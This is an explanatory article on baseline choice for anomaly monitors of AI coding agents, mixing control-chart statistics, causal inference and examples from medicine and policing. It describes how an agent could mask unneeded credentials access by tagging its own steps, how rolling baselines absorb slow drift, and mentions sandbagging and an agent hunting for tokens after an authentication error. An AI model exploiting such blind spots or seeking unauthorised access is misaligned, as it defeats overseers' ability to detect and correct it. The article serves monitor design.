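# Choosing What to Condition On When Monitoring AI Systems for Anomalous Behaviour

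## What is a conditioned baseline, and why use one?

An anomaly monitor for an AI system compares what the system does with what it normally does. Operators usually work out what is normal from a period of past behaviour that they believe was sound. They can define it broadly, as what the system does overall, or narrowly, as what it does on this kind of task, for this user, at this hour. The narrow definition is a conditioned baseline. It removes many false alarms, but it can also hide a real change if the misbehaviour affects one of the variables the baseline is conditioned on.

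A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits software for a user. Some of that work requires credentials files, which hold passwords and access tokens, but agents sometimes search for credentials without being asked. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit an authentication error during a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

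Suppose a company's AI agent opened a credentials file in 48 of every 1,000 sessions last month and 105 of every 1,000 this month. The agent may have started opening these files unnecessarily, or the company may have spent the month moving software onto new servers, which constantly requires credentials. Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends on the baseline its designers chose.

### Two baselines, two null hypotheses

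The *behaviour score*, S, is the quantity being monitored, in this example whether a credentials file is opened during a session. A *context variable*, C, is one whose changes the designers accept as an explanation for changes in S. Here, C is the kind of work. The *reference data* are the observations that the designers assume to be normal, in this case last month's sessions. The designers can use these data to estimate a *pooled baseline*, which is the overall distribution of S, or a *conditioned baseline*, which gives a separate distribution of S for each value of C.

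Suppose that last month the agent opened credentials in 1% of its 800 code-editing sessions and 20% of its 200 deployment sessions. That is 8 plus 40, or 48 sessions in total. The table compares this reference month with two possible versions of the next month.

| Month | Editing sessions | Deployment sessions | Openings observed | Expected, pooled | Expected, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
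| Reference month | 800 | 200 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| More deployment work | 500 | 500 | 105 | 48 | 105 |
| Less deployment work | 950 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 19.5 |

In the month with more deployment work, the observed count is more than eight standard deviations above the pooled expectation, even though the agent behaved in each kind of session exactly as it had before. In the month with less deployment work, the agent opened credentials more than twice as often as expected for the work it did, but a pooled monitor raises no alert because the total is the same as in the reference month.

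A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that nothing relevant has changed, and rejects it when the data would be very improbable if the statement were true. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, set out the two hypotheses at issue here. With a pooled baseline, the null hypothesis is that P(S), the overall distribution of the score, is the same in the new data as in the reference data. With a conditioned baseline, it is that P(S | C), the distribution of the score given the context, is the same, for every context that occurs in the new data. An identity connects them:

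P(S) = Σ P(S | C = c) × P(C = c), summed over all contexts c.

The overall distribution of an agent's behaviour can shift because the agent behaves differently within a context or because the mix of contexts has changed. A pooled test responds to both, while a conditioned test responds only to changes within a context. A conditioned test also needs *overlap*, meaning that every context in the new data must also occur in the reference data. If the agent migrates databases for the first time this month, last month's sessions provide no baseline for that work.

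Hospitals face the same choice when monitoring software. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions within 30 days. One criterion requires the algorithm's average predictive value to stay above a threshold, but performance within subgroups of patients can vary while the average stays the same. Another sets a threshold for each subgroup. This is stricter and more sensitive to shifts, but the hospital may need more data to set the thresholds and must test many hypotheses at once, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

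### Conditional anomaly detection

Much of the early work on conditioned baselines concerned medical errors. An ordinary anomaly detector that looks for unusual records in a hospital would mostly find patients with rare diseases. To catch mistakes, a hospital needs to find unusual *treatment* of patients who may themselves be ordinary.

Valko, Cooper and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*, divide the attributes of each record into context attributes, which describe the patient's condition, and target attributes, which describe what the doctors did and correspond to S. The same prescription may be normal for one condition and anomalous for another, and a detector that uses only the drug cannot tell these cases apart. A conditional detector estimates the probability of the target attributes given the context and flags a record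 when that probability is small.

Valko and colleagues tested this on decisions to treat pneumonia patients in hospital or at home. Three physicians reviewed each of 100 cases and between them judged 23 of the decisions anomalous. The detector estimated how probable each decision was, using either all the other 2,286 patients or only the 40 most similar. With false alarms limited to 5% of normal cases, a simple probabilistic model fitted to all the other patients scored 11.6%, on a scale where chance gives 2.5% and perfect detection gives 100%. The same model fitted to the 40 most similar patients scored between 16.4% and 17.6%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The narrower comparison helped, but the detectors still missed most of the anomalous decisions.

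A larger study gives a better idea of what such alerts are worth. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. They trained a separate model for each laboratory test and each drug, and scored every action y, given the patient's state x, as

anomaly score = 1 − P(y | x).

If doctors give a certain drug to 97% of patients in a given state, omitting it has a probability of 0.03 and a score of 0.97. The system recomputed the score a day later and kept the lower value, so it raised an alert only if the action stayed unusual as the patient's state changed.

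Fifteen physicians then reviewed 222 of the alerts, with three physicians assessing each one. At least two of the three found the alert useful in 55% of cases, from 25% for the weakest anomalies to 66% for the strongest. The researchers deliberately picked more of the strong anomalies for review, so the 55% figure would be too optimistic for a hospital that acted on every alert.

A missing context variable caused one of the false alarms. Patients normally receive heparin, which prevents blood clots, after heart surgery. One patient was not getting it two days after an operation, and the system recommended that the doctors continue it. But the patient had gone back to surgery for persistent bleeding, which the staff had recorded only in free-text notes that the system did not use. Omitting heparin was sensible given the bleeding, but it was unusual given x, which did not include that information.

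Agent monitoring can run into the same gap. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies of agent records, treats permission information (which access an agent had, and for what) as a separate category. A log of identities and actions does not supply this information, so authorised and unauthorised openings of a credentials file may leave identical entries, which no choice of baseline will separate.

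### Control charts and the price of an alarm

A baseline gives an expected value, but the operators still have to decide how far from it an observation may fall before someone investigates. The standard tool for that is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924 and which factories and hospitals still use. It plots a statistic over time. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, a centre line marks the mean of the process when it is "in control", and nearly all points should fall between an upper and a lower control limit as long as the process stays in control.

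The usual limits lie three standard deviations either side of the centre line. If the statistic follows a normal distribution, a point falls outside them by chance with probability 0.0027. The coding agent averages 48 openings a month with a standard deviation of about 6.8, so its limits are roughly 28 and 68, and a count of 105 is far outside them. On a conditioned chart, the centre line moves with the month's work. In the month with more deployment sessions, the centre line is at 105, so the same count falls exactly on it.

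Engineers describe a chart's performance by its *average run length*, the average number of points before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a textbook appendix on statistical process control, gives a formula for each case. When nothing has changed, the average run length is 1/α, where α is the chance that a single point raises a false alarm. With three-sigma limits that is 1/0.0027, or one false alarm in about 370 points, which is about one a year for a chart with one point a day. After a real change, the average run length is 1/(1 − β), where β is the chance that a single point fails to raise an alarm.

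Narrower limits detect shifts sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, if the mean shifts by three standard deviations, half of all points fall outside the limits and the alarm comes after two points on average. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 points to detect. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations reduces that to about 6, but false alarms then occur every 22 points on average instead of every 370.

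For small, lasting shifts there is a better instrument, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It keeps a running total

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + z(t) − k),

where z(t) is the number of standard deviations by which the newest point exceeds its expected value and k is a small allowance. In a stable process the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. With k at one half, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds about half a unit per point, and the total passes a threshold of 5 after some ten points.

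All these figures assume that the baseline is right and that chance variation follows the normal curve, but counts of rare events do not follow it. NIST gives the example of a process that averages 0.8 events per period, for which the three-sigma rule sets the upper limit at 3.48. The count exceeds that limit by chance with probability 0.009, several times the normal-curve rate for one side of the chart. A single user's weekly count of credentials openings could easily follow a similar pattern.

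### Why operators condition

Much of the variation in a system's workload is of no interest. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a vision system whose reference images come from both day and night. A pooled detector compares each new batch with the reference images as a whole, so it raises an alarm every night just because it is dark. Search engines see surges of similar queries when a news story breaks, and food-delivery orders change with the weather.

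Operators who are tired of such alarms commonly make the detector less sensitive. Cobb and Van Looveren object that this also makes it less able to detect the changes that matter. In the coding agent example, the company would have to raise its pooled limit above 105 to tolerate a month heavy with deployment work. In an ordinary month, with 48 openings expected, the agent could then double its rate in every kind of session without setting off an alarm.

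Experiments on AI agents have produced many false alarms of this kind. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted CUSUM monitors to healthy agent runs, using signals such as the text of each step, the tools called and the errors returned. A monitor fitted to one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs when applied to another, Llama 3.1 8B, on matched tasks and tools. It was barely better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, scoring 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refitting it to healthy Llama runs raised the score to 0.885. The context variable here is which model is running. Conditioning did not eliminate false alarms, however. In a separate set of runs, a baseline matched for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, still gave false alarms on 36% of healthy episodes.

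At the scale of a large AI company, even a low false-alarm rate creates many false alarms to investigate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the system. If OpenAI had tested each run separately at the three-sigma rate, ten million healthy runs would have produced 27,000 false alarms.

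People also stop reading alarms that are usually wrong. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite studies of drug-safety systems in which doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts, and warn that some of the dismissed alerts may have mattered. Similarly, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Baselines for sandbagging and evaluation awareness

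A model is *sandbagging* when it performs below its true capability on an evaluation, whether deliberately or because training instilled the behaviour. Nobody observes true capability directly, so a test for sandbagging must estimate what the model would score at full effort, perhaps from the scores of similar models or from the same model's scores under other conditions. The model's past scores on the same evaluation are unsuitable if it was already sandbagging then.

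*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. Researchers call it verbalised when the model writes the suspicion in its reasoning. To test for it, evaluators need a baseline from comparable tasks that the model takes to be real use, so that a difference in what the model writes or does reflects the signs of a test rather than the difficulty or subject of the task. Evaluators can add or remove those signs, but they cannot directly set what the model believes.

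## How can a good predictor of behaviour hide a change in it?

Designers who want few false alarms tend to pick context variables that predict the behaviour score well. Some, such as the tasks users bring, predict the score because they are external causes of the behaviour. Others predict it because the agent's own behaviour affects them, so they may change along with any misbehaviour. The two kinds can look identical in the records.

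### One set of records, two explanations

The following example is invented. A coding agent works in steps, and each step carries a tag for the kind of work. In the reference month, 5% of steps have the tag "authentication". The agent opens a credentials file in 30% of those steps and in 1% of the others, so its overall rate is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0245, or 2.45%.

The next month, 25% of steps have the tag. The rates within each kind of step have not moved, but the overall rate is now

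0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0825, or 8.25%.

Over 10,000 steps, the agent opens credentials 825 times. The pooled baseline predicts 245 openings, so a pooled monitor raises an alarm. The conditioned baseline predicts 750 openings in the 2,500 tagged steps and 75 in the other 7,500. This total of 825 matches the observed number, so the conditioned monitor raises no alarm.

If users spent the month rebuilding their login systems, the monitor is right to raise no alert, because the agent did what it always does with such work. But suppose the agent assigns the tags itself, and the company's software lets it open credentials files only in steps tagged "authentication". An agent that had begun to seek access could get it by giving more steps that tag. The 580 extra openings would then be the misbehaviour the company wanted to catch.

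The records of S and C are identical in the two cases, so any test that uses only those records gives the same result in both, however many the company collects. The company needs other information, such as who asked for the work or whether the tasks required the files. The ambiguity is realistic, since "authentication" would have been a fair tag for the search in the incident from Anthropic's log, where an agent hit an authentication error and went looking for other tokens.

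A pooled monitor can also miss a change, as it did in the month with less deployment work. Suppose that the tag disappears and the agent now opens credentials in 2.45% of untagged steps instead of 1%. The overall rate is still 2.45%, so the pooled monitor raises no alarm. The conditioned baseline predicts 100 openings in 10,000 untagged steps, but the agent makes 245. If the steps are independent, that is more than 14 standard deviations above the prediction, so the conditioned monitor raises an alarm.

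Real changes will often affect both the share of steps that are tagged and the rate of openings within them. Suppose the tagged share rises to 25% and the rate within tagged steps rises from 30% to 33%. The agent makes 900 openings, 655 more than in the reference month. The change in tags raises the conditioned baseline by 580. If the agent's misbehaviour caused that change, those 580 openings are *absorbed signal*, the part of a real change that is attributed to C and so not reported. The other 75 put the total about three standard deviations above expectation, at the usual control limit.

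### What the conditioned monitor discards

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. With P as the reference distribution and Q as the new one, it is

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) × ln[Q(x) / P(x)], summed over all outcomes x.

The logarithm compares the probabilities the two distributions give an outcome, and the sum averages that comparison over the new data. The result is zero only if the distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

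A chain rule splits the divergence of the full records, which contain both S and C:

D(Q(S, C) ‖ P(S, C)) = D(Q(C) ‖ P(C)) + Σ Q(c) × D(Q(S | c) ‖ P(S | c)).

In words, the total change equals the change in the mix of contexts plus the average change in behaviour within contexts, where each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the new data. When the tagged share rises from 5% to 25%, the change in the mix is

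0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.95) = 0.402 − 0.177 = 0.225 nats.

The rates within tags have not changed, so the change in behaviour within contexts is zero. The table gives the same calculation for all three versions of the example. Its last column gives the divergence in the overall rate of openings, which is all a pooled monitor can use.

| New month | Change in tag mix | Change within tags | Total change | Change in overall rate |
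|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tagged, same rates | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.044 |
| None tagged, other steps at 2.45% | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0 |
| 25% tagged, tagged steps at 33% | 0.225 | 0.0005 | 0.226 | 0.054 |

A conditioned monitor tests only for changes within a context, so it uses the "change within tags" column and discards the "change in tag mix" column. That is a sound way to ignore shifts in workload, but in the first row the entire change is in the tag mix, and the monitor misses it.

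At 0.225 nats per step, the evidence reaches 4.5 nats after 20 steps, and the records are then typically about 90 times as probable under the new distribution as under the old one. The pooled monitor, at 0.044 nats per step, needs about five times as many steps to gather the same evidence. The company could recover the discarded evidence by separately charting how often each tag occurs. That chart would quickly show the rise in authentication steps, but it would also raise an alarm whenever users brought more authentication work.

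### The causal role of the context variable

Statisticians face a closely related problem when they decide which variables to control for in a regression. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) covers whether controlling for another variable brings the estimated effect of a treatment on an outcome closer to the truth. For a monitor, the treatment is the hazard that operators want to detect, such as a new version of the model that seeks access it does not need. The outcome is the behaviour score, and the candidate control is the context variable.

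The easiest case is when C is an outside cause, meaning that C affects S and the hazard does not affect C. If users decide what work the agent gets, conditioning on the work removes variation unrelated to the hazard. This introduces no bias and may make the estimate more precise.

Conditioning becomes necessary when an outside cause also determines where the hazard could appear. For example, the company might give the new model version first to its infrastructure team, where half of all steps concern authentication. The new version would then open credentials in 15.5% of its steps, against 2.45% for the company as a whole, even if it behaved exactly like the old one. To see that the behaviour had not changed, the company would have to compare the two versions within each kind of work.

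A *mediator* lies on the causal path from the hazard to the behaviour. In the unfavourable reading of the invented example, the new version tags more steps "authentication", and the tag gives it access to more files. Conditioning on the tag blocks the path by which the hazard raises the number of openings. Cinelli and colleagues call the result overcontrol bias, and epidemiologists call it overadjustment bias. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (Schisterman and colleagues, 2009) defines it as control for an intermediate variable or for a proxy that descends from one. The proxy case arises in agent monitoring if the company ignores the agent's tags and has a classifier guess the kind of work from the agent's actions. The guesses still depend on what the agent chose to do, so conditioning on them removes part of the signal.

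Sometimes the operators do want to block that path. They may already check separately which steps the agent starts, and want to know only whether it opens more files than it should within an authentication step. That question concerns the direct effect of the hazard, so holding the mediator fixed is correct, as long as nothing unrecorded influences both the tag and the file openings.

If something does, the tag is also a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Selecting on a collider creates an association between its causes. Cinelli and colleagues take the standard example from epidemiology. Babies whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so if the mother did not smoke, the low weight must have another cause, such as malnutrition or a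 birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

An agent monitor could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company flags sessions that request elevated access. In the reference month it flags 100 sessions, all for server maintenance, and the agent opens credentials in 40 of them. A new version behaves the same way in maintenance sessions, but also requests elevated access in 100 ordinary sessions and opens credentials in 20 of those. The rate among flagged sessions falls from 40% to 30%. A monitor that looks for increases within flagged sessions would record an improvement, although the agent now opens credentials in 20 ordinary sessions, where it had hardly ever done so before. *Not always towards the null*, an epidemiology paper on overadjustment, states in its title that the bias does not always shrink an effect towards zero.

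C may also be a consequence of the behaviour. Suppose that the operating system writes an audit record for 90% of steps that open credentials and, by mistake, for 1% of other steps. The record is an excellent predictor of openings. But when the overall rate of openings rises from 2.45% to 8.25%, audit records become more common too, and a monitor that conditions on them discards about 69% of the divergence in the openings. If the audit were perfect, the monitor would discard all of the divergence, because a step would have a record exactly when it contained an opening, both before and after the change.

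Cinelli and colleagues describe an exception that makes this error harder to notice. If the treatment has no effect on the outcome and does not influence the consequence by some other route, controlling for the consequence still gives the correct estimate of zero. A company that tested such a monitor on months when nothing had changed would see no extra false alarms and might conclude that the audit record was a good context variable.

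Finally, C may be a proxy for the hazard itself, as the model's version number can be. Conditioning on version makes sense because versions differ in harmless ways, and in Dubey's experiments with Qwen and Llama, a baseline from one model could produce many false alarms on another. But if the company fits a fresh baseline to each version's first weeks, and a version seeks access from its first day, the baseline will include that behaviour as normal. Dubey avoided this by refitting the monitor only to healthy runs, which requires an independent way to tell which runs are healthy. A session-level suspicion score raises the same problem. If the reference data already contain some misbehaviour, the baseline will include a high rate of openings for suspicious sessions, so a rise in the number of such sessions will raise the expected count along with the observed one.

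Cinelli and colleagues show that timing alone does not determine which variables are safe to condition on. Even a variable fixed before the hazard could act can be a collider of two unrecorded causes, one linked to the treatment and the other to the outcome, while a later variable can be harmless if it is not on any relevant path between treatment and outcome. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, had already concluded that no single policy suits every observational study, because estimates can be biased with or without adjustment for variables that the treatment may have affected.

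This can happen with the authentication tag, which partly reflects what users asked for and partly what the agent chose. Conditioning on the tag hides the agent's choices, but ignoring it leaves the workload uncontrolled, since the company may not have recorded users' requests in any other form. The time rule is still a sensible default for a monitor, because an agent cannot change a request that a user has already typed, but it does not replace a diagram of what causes what.

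Choosing variables by how well they predict the behaviour is a worse default. Mediators, consequences and proxies for the hazard often lie closer to the behaviour than outside causes do, so a search for the strongest predictors will tend to favour them. *Not always towards the null* names data-driven selection and disciplinary habit as the typical sources of overadjustment. It cites a review of studies of multiple risk factors, where about 70% of the studies adjusted for every potential risk factor at once.

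### Included-variable bias and New York's police stops

In research on discrimination, *included-variable bias* is the error of adjusting for something that should not count as an explanation. The classic legal case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with job performance. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues) presents a simple model of the case. An employee's experience, E, is a number between 0 and 1. Employees with a diploma are promoted with probability E, and those without one are never promoted. Race does not enter the decision, but it has a correlation ρ with holding a diploma.

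The racial gap in promotions is zero among employees with the same experience and diploma status, but averages ρ/2 among employees matched only on experience. If ρ is −0.4, for example, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees hold diplomas, and the company promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees. Controlling for the diploma removes this gap of 20 percentage points. The regression correctly describes how the company decides, but it tests whether the company treats people differently because of race, and the court wanted to know whether the requirement disadvantaged Black employees without good reason.

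The diploma corresponds to the authentication tag. It helps predict the outcome because the company promotes nobody without one, but that does not make it a justification.

Leaving variables out has its own danger, *omitted-variable bias*. Some differences between groups are legitimate reasons for different decisions, and a comparison that ignores them will find discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues try to deal with both errors by a method they call risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps:

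1. Use all the available information to estimate the risk that would justify the decision. For a frisk, a pat-down for weapons, this is the probability that the person is carrying one.
2. Compare the groups' decision rates after adjusting for that estimated risk alone.
3. Calculate how far the result could move if the risk estimates were wrong.

They applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. They trained the risk model on frisks from the first two years, for which the records show whether officers found a weapon, and measured disparities in the last two. Before any adjustment, officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the approximate odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians.

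| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for everything removed most of the disparity, partly because one of the variables was whether the officer had noted "furtive movements", which correlates with race but barely predicts whether someone has a weapon. Adjusting for risk alone made the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black pedestrians and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic pedestrians. A proper adjustment can therefore increase a measured disparity.

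The true disparity in the real data is unknown, so the researchers also built an artificial population in which they could calculate it. The true odds in that population were 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The regression with every control showed comparable frisk rates across the groups, while the risk-adjusted version gave estimates very close to the true odds.

Omitted variables could affect the New York result, because officers see things that they do not write down, and some of those things may be good evidence of a weapon. In one check, Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. The result is more fragile in the precincts with the highest share of non-white stops, where they found that an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the risk estimates could be enough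 to reverse the disparity. That error is large relative to an average risk of about 1.7%, but they obtained a similar one in a simulation with severe unrecorded confounding.

The method also cannot undo the conditioning already in the data, which contain only people whom officers decided to stop. The lower weapon rate among minority pedestrians is some evidence that officers stopped them on weaker grounds. An analysis of frisks takes those stops as given, just as an audit of flagged agent sessions takes the flags as given.

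The approach carries over to agents reasonably well. The company could estimate how likely each task is to *need* credentials and condition on that, rather than on everything that predicts credentials openings. In the invented example, suppose that the agent originally opened credentials files only when the task needed them. If users brought the extra authentication work, reviewers should find that about 30% of tagged steps still need a credentials file, which makes the expected count 825, the same as the actual count. If the agent has been tagging steps to gain access, reviewers might find a need in only 10% of tagged steps. The expected count is then 325 (250 from tagged steps and 75 from the rest), well below the 825 actual openings.

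The estimate of need is the weak point. Reviewers can usually judge whether the agent used a file it opened, but they have more trouble judging whether it needed to open one at a step where it didn't, much as nobody knows whether a pedestrian officers did not frisk was armed. If reviewers rely on the agent's own description of the task, the estimate becomes another mediator.

### Variables produced by the run being judged

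A log of an agent's run contains hundreds of possible context variables, including the number of steps, the tools called and the errors returned. Nearly all of them come from the same run as the behaviour being examined. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) addresses this problem in a simpler setting, the comparison of two image classifiers. Training the same classifier twice gives slightly different accuracy because of random choices during training, so researchers train each one many times and compare the averages. Huang asks whether measurements from early in training can explain some of the random variation.

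A company that tests a new web page on half its users can make a similar adjustment for how active each user was before the test. The page cannot have changed that earlier activity, so the adjustment is unlikely to remove part of the page's effect. Adjusting for measurements taken early in training is riskier. One model may have a lower validation loss, a measure of error on held-out images, because it is the better model, so adjusting for that loss could remove part of the difference between the models.

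In a made-up example, model A has an average early loss of 1.0 and a final accuracy of 80%, and model B has an average early loss of 1.5 and a final accuracy of 70%. Within each model, runs with 0.1 more early loss end up 2 points less accurate. In a single regression across both models, B's higher early loss therefore accounts for its entire 10-point deficit, and the regression shows no difference between the models.

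Huang avoids this by adjusting each model only against its own runs:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy − θ × (early loss − that model's average early loss).

The coefficient θ is also specific to the model. A run of model B with a loss of 1.6 is corrected for being 0.1 above B's average, not for being 0.6 above A's. The corrections average out to zero within each model, so the reported difference is always the raw one, here 10 points, and only the estimate of its uncertainty changes.

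Huang tested the method on 450 training runs, 50 for each combination of three model designs and three image datasets. To check for false differences, Huang repeatedly split the 50 runs of a single model into two groups of 25 and compared them as if they were different models. The adjusted 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference of zero 94.8% of the time on average, so the adjustment caused little distortion. The gain in precision was modest and depended on having enough runs. Picking the logged measurement that correlated best with final accuracy often made the estimates noisier, which is another reason not to choose context variables by predictive power alone.

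An agent monitor can use this method by treating each month as Huang treats a model. It would use the tags to account for variation between sessions within a month, but would not adjust the monthly average. In the invented example, it would still report a rise from 2.45% to 8.25%, so the agent could not hide the 580 extra openings by changing its tags. But the company would lose the main benefit of a conditioned baseline, because the monitor would raise the same alarm whenever users really did bring more authentication work.

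## What if the baseline is the system's own recent behaviour?

A system's behaviour yesterday is often the best available predictor of its behaviour today, so many monitors use recent values of the behaviour score S as their context variable. For example, a monitor might compare the number of times an agent opened credentials today with the daily average over the last 30 days. The baseline then adjusts to changes in the workload even if nobody has recorded what the work was, but it also adjusts to changes in the agent. If the agent's behaviour changes permanently, each new day adds more of the changed behaviour to the average, and the expected value moves towards the new level.

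### Charts of forecast errors

The control charts described so far assume that successive points are independent, but they are often *autocorrelated*, meaning that high values tend to follow high values. A vat of chemicals cools slowly, so two temperature readings a minute apart are nearly equal. A coding agent's behaviour can be autocorrelated too, because a project that requires many credentials may last two weeks, and an agent with persistent memory carries its notes from one session to the next. A chart that doesn't account for this can raise a string of false alarms during a single busy spell.

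The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) lists two main approaches to such data. Engineers can adjust the limits of an ordinary control chart, or they can fit a time-series model and chart its residuals, the differences between each observation and the model's forecast of it. Residual charts date from the late 1980s. If the model is right, the residuals are independent, so the standard limits give false alarms at the intended rate.

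The simplest such model is the first-order autoregressive process,

S(t) = μ + φ × [S(t−1) − μ] + ε(t),

where μ is the long-run mean, φ is the strength of the autocorrelation and ε(t) is fresh random variation. With φ at 0.9, if yesterday's count was 10 above the mean, the forecast for today is 9 above it.

### How a lasting shift fades

Suppose that from a certain day the agent opens δ more credentials files every day than it otherwise would. The forecast for that day uses the previous day's count, which was normal, so the forecast error contains the whole of δ. On the second day the count is again δ too high, but the forecast now uses the first day's inflated count and is φδ too high itself. The expected error is therefore

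δ − φδ = (1 − φ)δ,

and it stays there. With φ at 0.9, a lasting increase of 20 openings a day produces an error of 20 on the first day and 2 on every day after that. Quality engineers call this *forecast recovery*, the subject of a paper by Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*.

Another common baseline is the exponentially weighted forecast, F, which moves a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new observation:

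F(t+1) = F(t) + λ × [S(t) − F(t)].

Each update closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, so the expected error k observations after the first is δ(1 − λ)^k. If λ is 0.2, about 11% of the shift remains after ten further observations. With a plain average of the last 30 days, the expected error falls by one thirtieth of the shift each day. The table compares how much of a lasting shift remains in the forecast error.

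| Baseline | First observation | 1 later | 10 later | 30 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Exponentially weighted, λ = 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Exponentially weighted, λ = 0.02 | 100% | 98% | 82% | 55% |
| Average of the previous 30 | 100% | 97% | 67% | 0% |

*Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) describes this as a limited window for catching the shift. If the chart doesn't detect the shift while the errors are still large, it may never do so.

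How much a monitor loses this way depends on whether the autoregressive model is correct. If a healthy agent's daily counts do wander as the model describes, they will often stay above the mean for a week or more by chance. A small lasting increase then looks much like ordinary variation and is hard to detect with any chart. But if the counts vary independently around a fixed mean, a frozen baseline would show the full shift every day, while an exponentially weighted baseline discards that evidence with no offsetting benefit.

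The derivation also assumes that the extra openings arrive as a sudden, constant addition to the count. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation*, a paper on whether to chart observations or residuals, points out that in many industrial processes a disturbance is subject to the same inertia as the rest of the process. In the autoregressive model, this means adding a small constant d to ε(t) each day. The forecast error then includes d every day, while the raw count gradually rises by up to d/(1 − φ), which is ten times d when φ is 0.9. A chart of the raw counts can work well in that case. An agent that stores its shortcuts in memory and builds on them in later sessions could plausibly drift like this.

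### Run lengths in simulation

Dyer and colleagues measured the effect on three charts of forecast errors. An individuals chart plots each error separately. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average that gives recent errors the most weight, and a combined chart uses both methods. They set each chart to give one false alarm in 300 points on average, then added a lasting shift equal to one standard deviation of the forecast error. The table shows the average number of points before an alarm, over 10,000 simulated runs.

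| φ | Shift left after the first point | Individuals | EWMA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 53% | 119 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 290 | 194 | 242 |

With φ at 0.95, the individuals chart took 290 points to raise an alarm, hardly fewer than the 300 it would take if nothing had changed. The chart had a 2.5% chance of raising an alarm on the first point, when the shift was present in full. If that chance had stayed the same, the alarm would have come after about 40 points.

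These figures somewhat overstate how much forecasting delays detection, because any chart would be slow to detect a shift as small as the simulated one. When φ is 0.95, the standard deviation of the raw series is about three times that of the forecast errors, so the simulated shift was less than a third of a standard deviation of the raw series.

Larger shifts give more uneven results. With φ at 0.95, a shift of three standard deviations would push the first error over the limit about half the time. In the other half, the individuals chart would then have to detect a shift of only 0.15 standard deviations. An average run length does not show this mixture of immediate and very late alarms, so Dyer and colleagues also report the share of runs with an alarm within the first few points, a measure they trace to earlier work on forecast recovery. They found that the EWMA chart was usually best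 for small shifts and the individuals chart for detecting large ones immediately. Like Lin and Adams in 1996, they favoured the combined chart as a compromise.

### Rolling windows and retrained detectors

An AI monitor with a rolling window has the same weakness, even if its designers don't think of it as a forecast. So does a detector that a company retrains each month on the previous month's logs, except that most of the shift disappears at each retraining.

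Slow drift is harder to catch than a sudden shift because it never produces a large first error. Suppose an agent normally opens credentials in 48 of 1,000 sessions a day, and that number rises by one every five days. An exponentially weighted baseline trails a steady rise by the daily increase divided by λ. With λ at 0.2, the gap is 0.2/0.2, or one session, which is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If the monitor also widens its limits as the counts grow, it will raise hardly any more alarms than usual, even though the agent will be opening credentials twice as often after eight months. With a frozen baseline and an upper limit of 68, the average count would reach the limit after 100 days.

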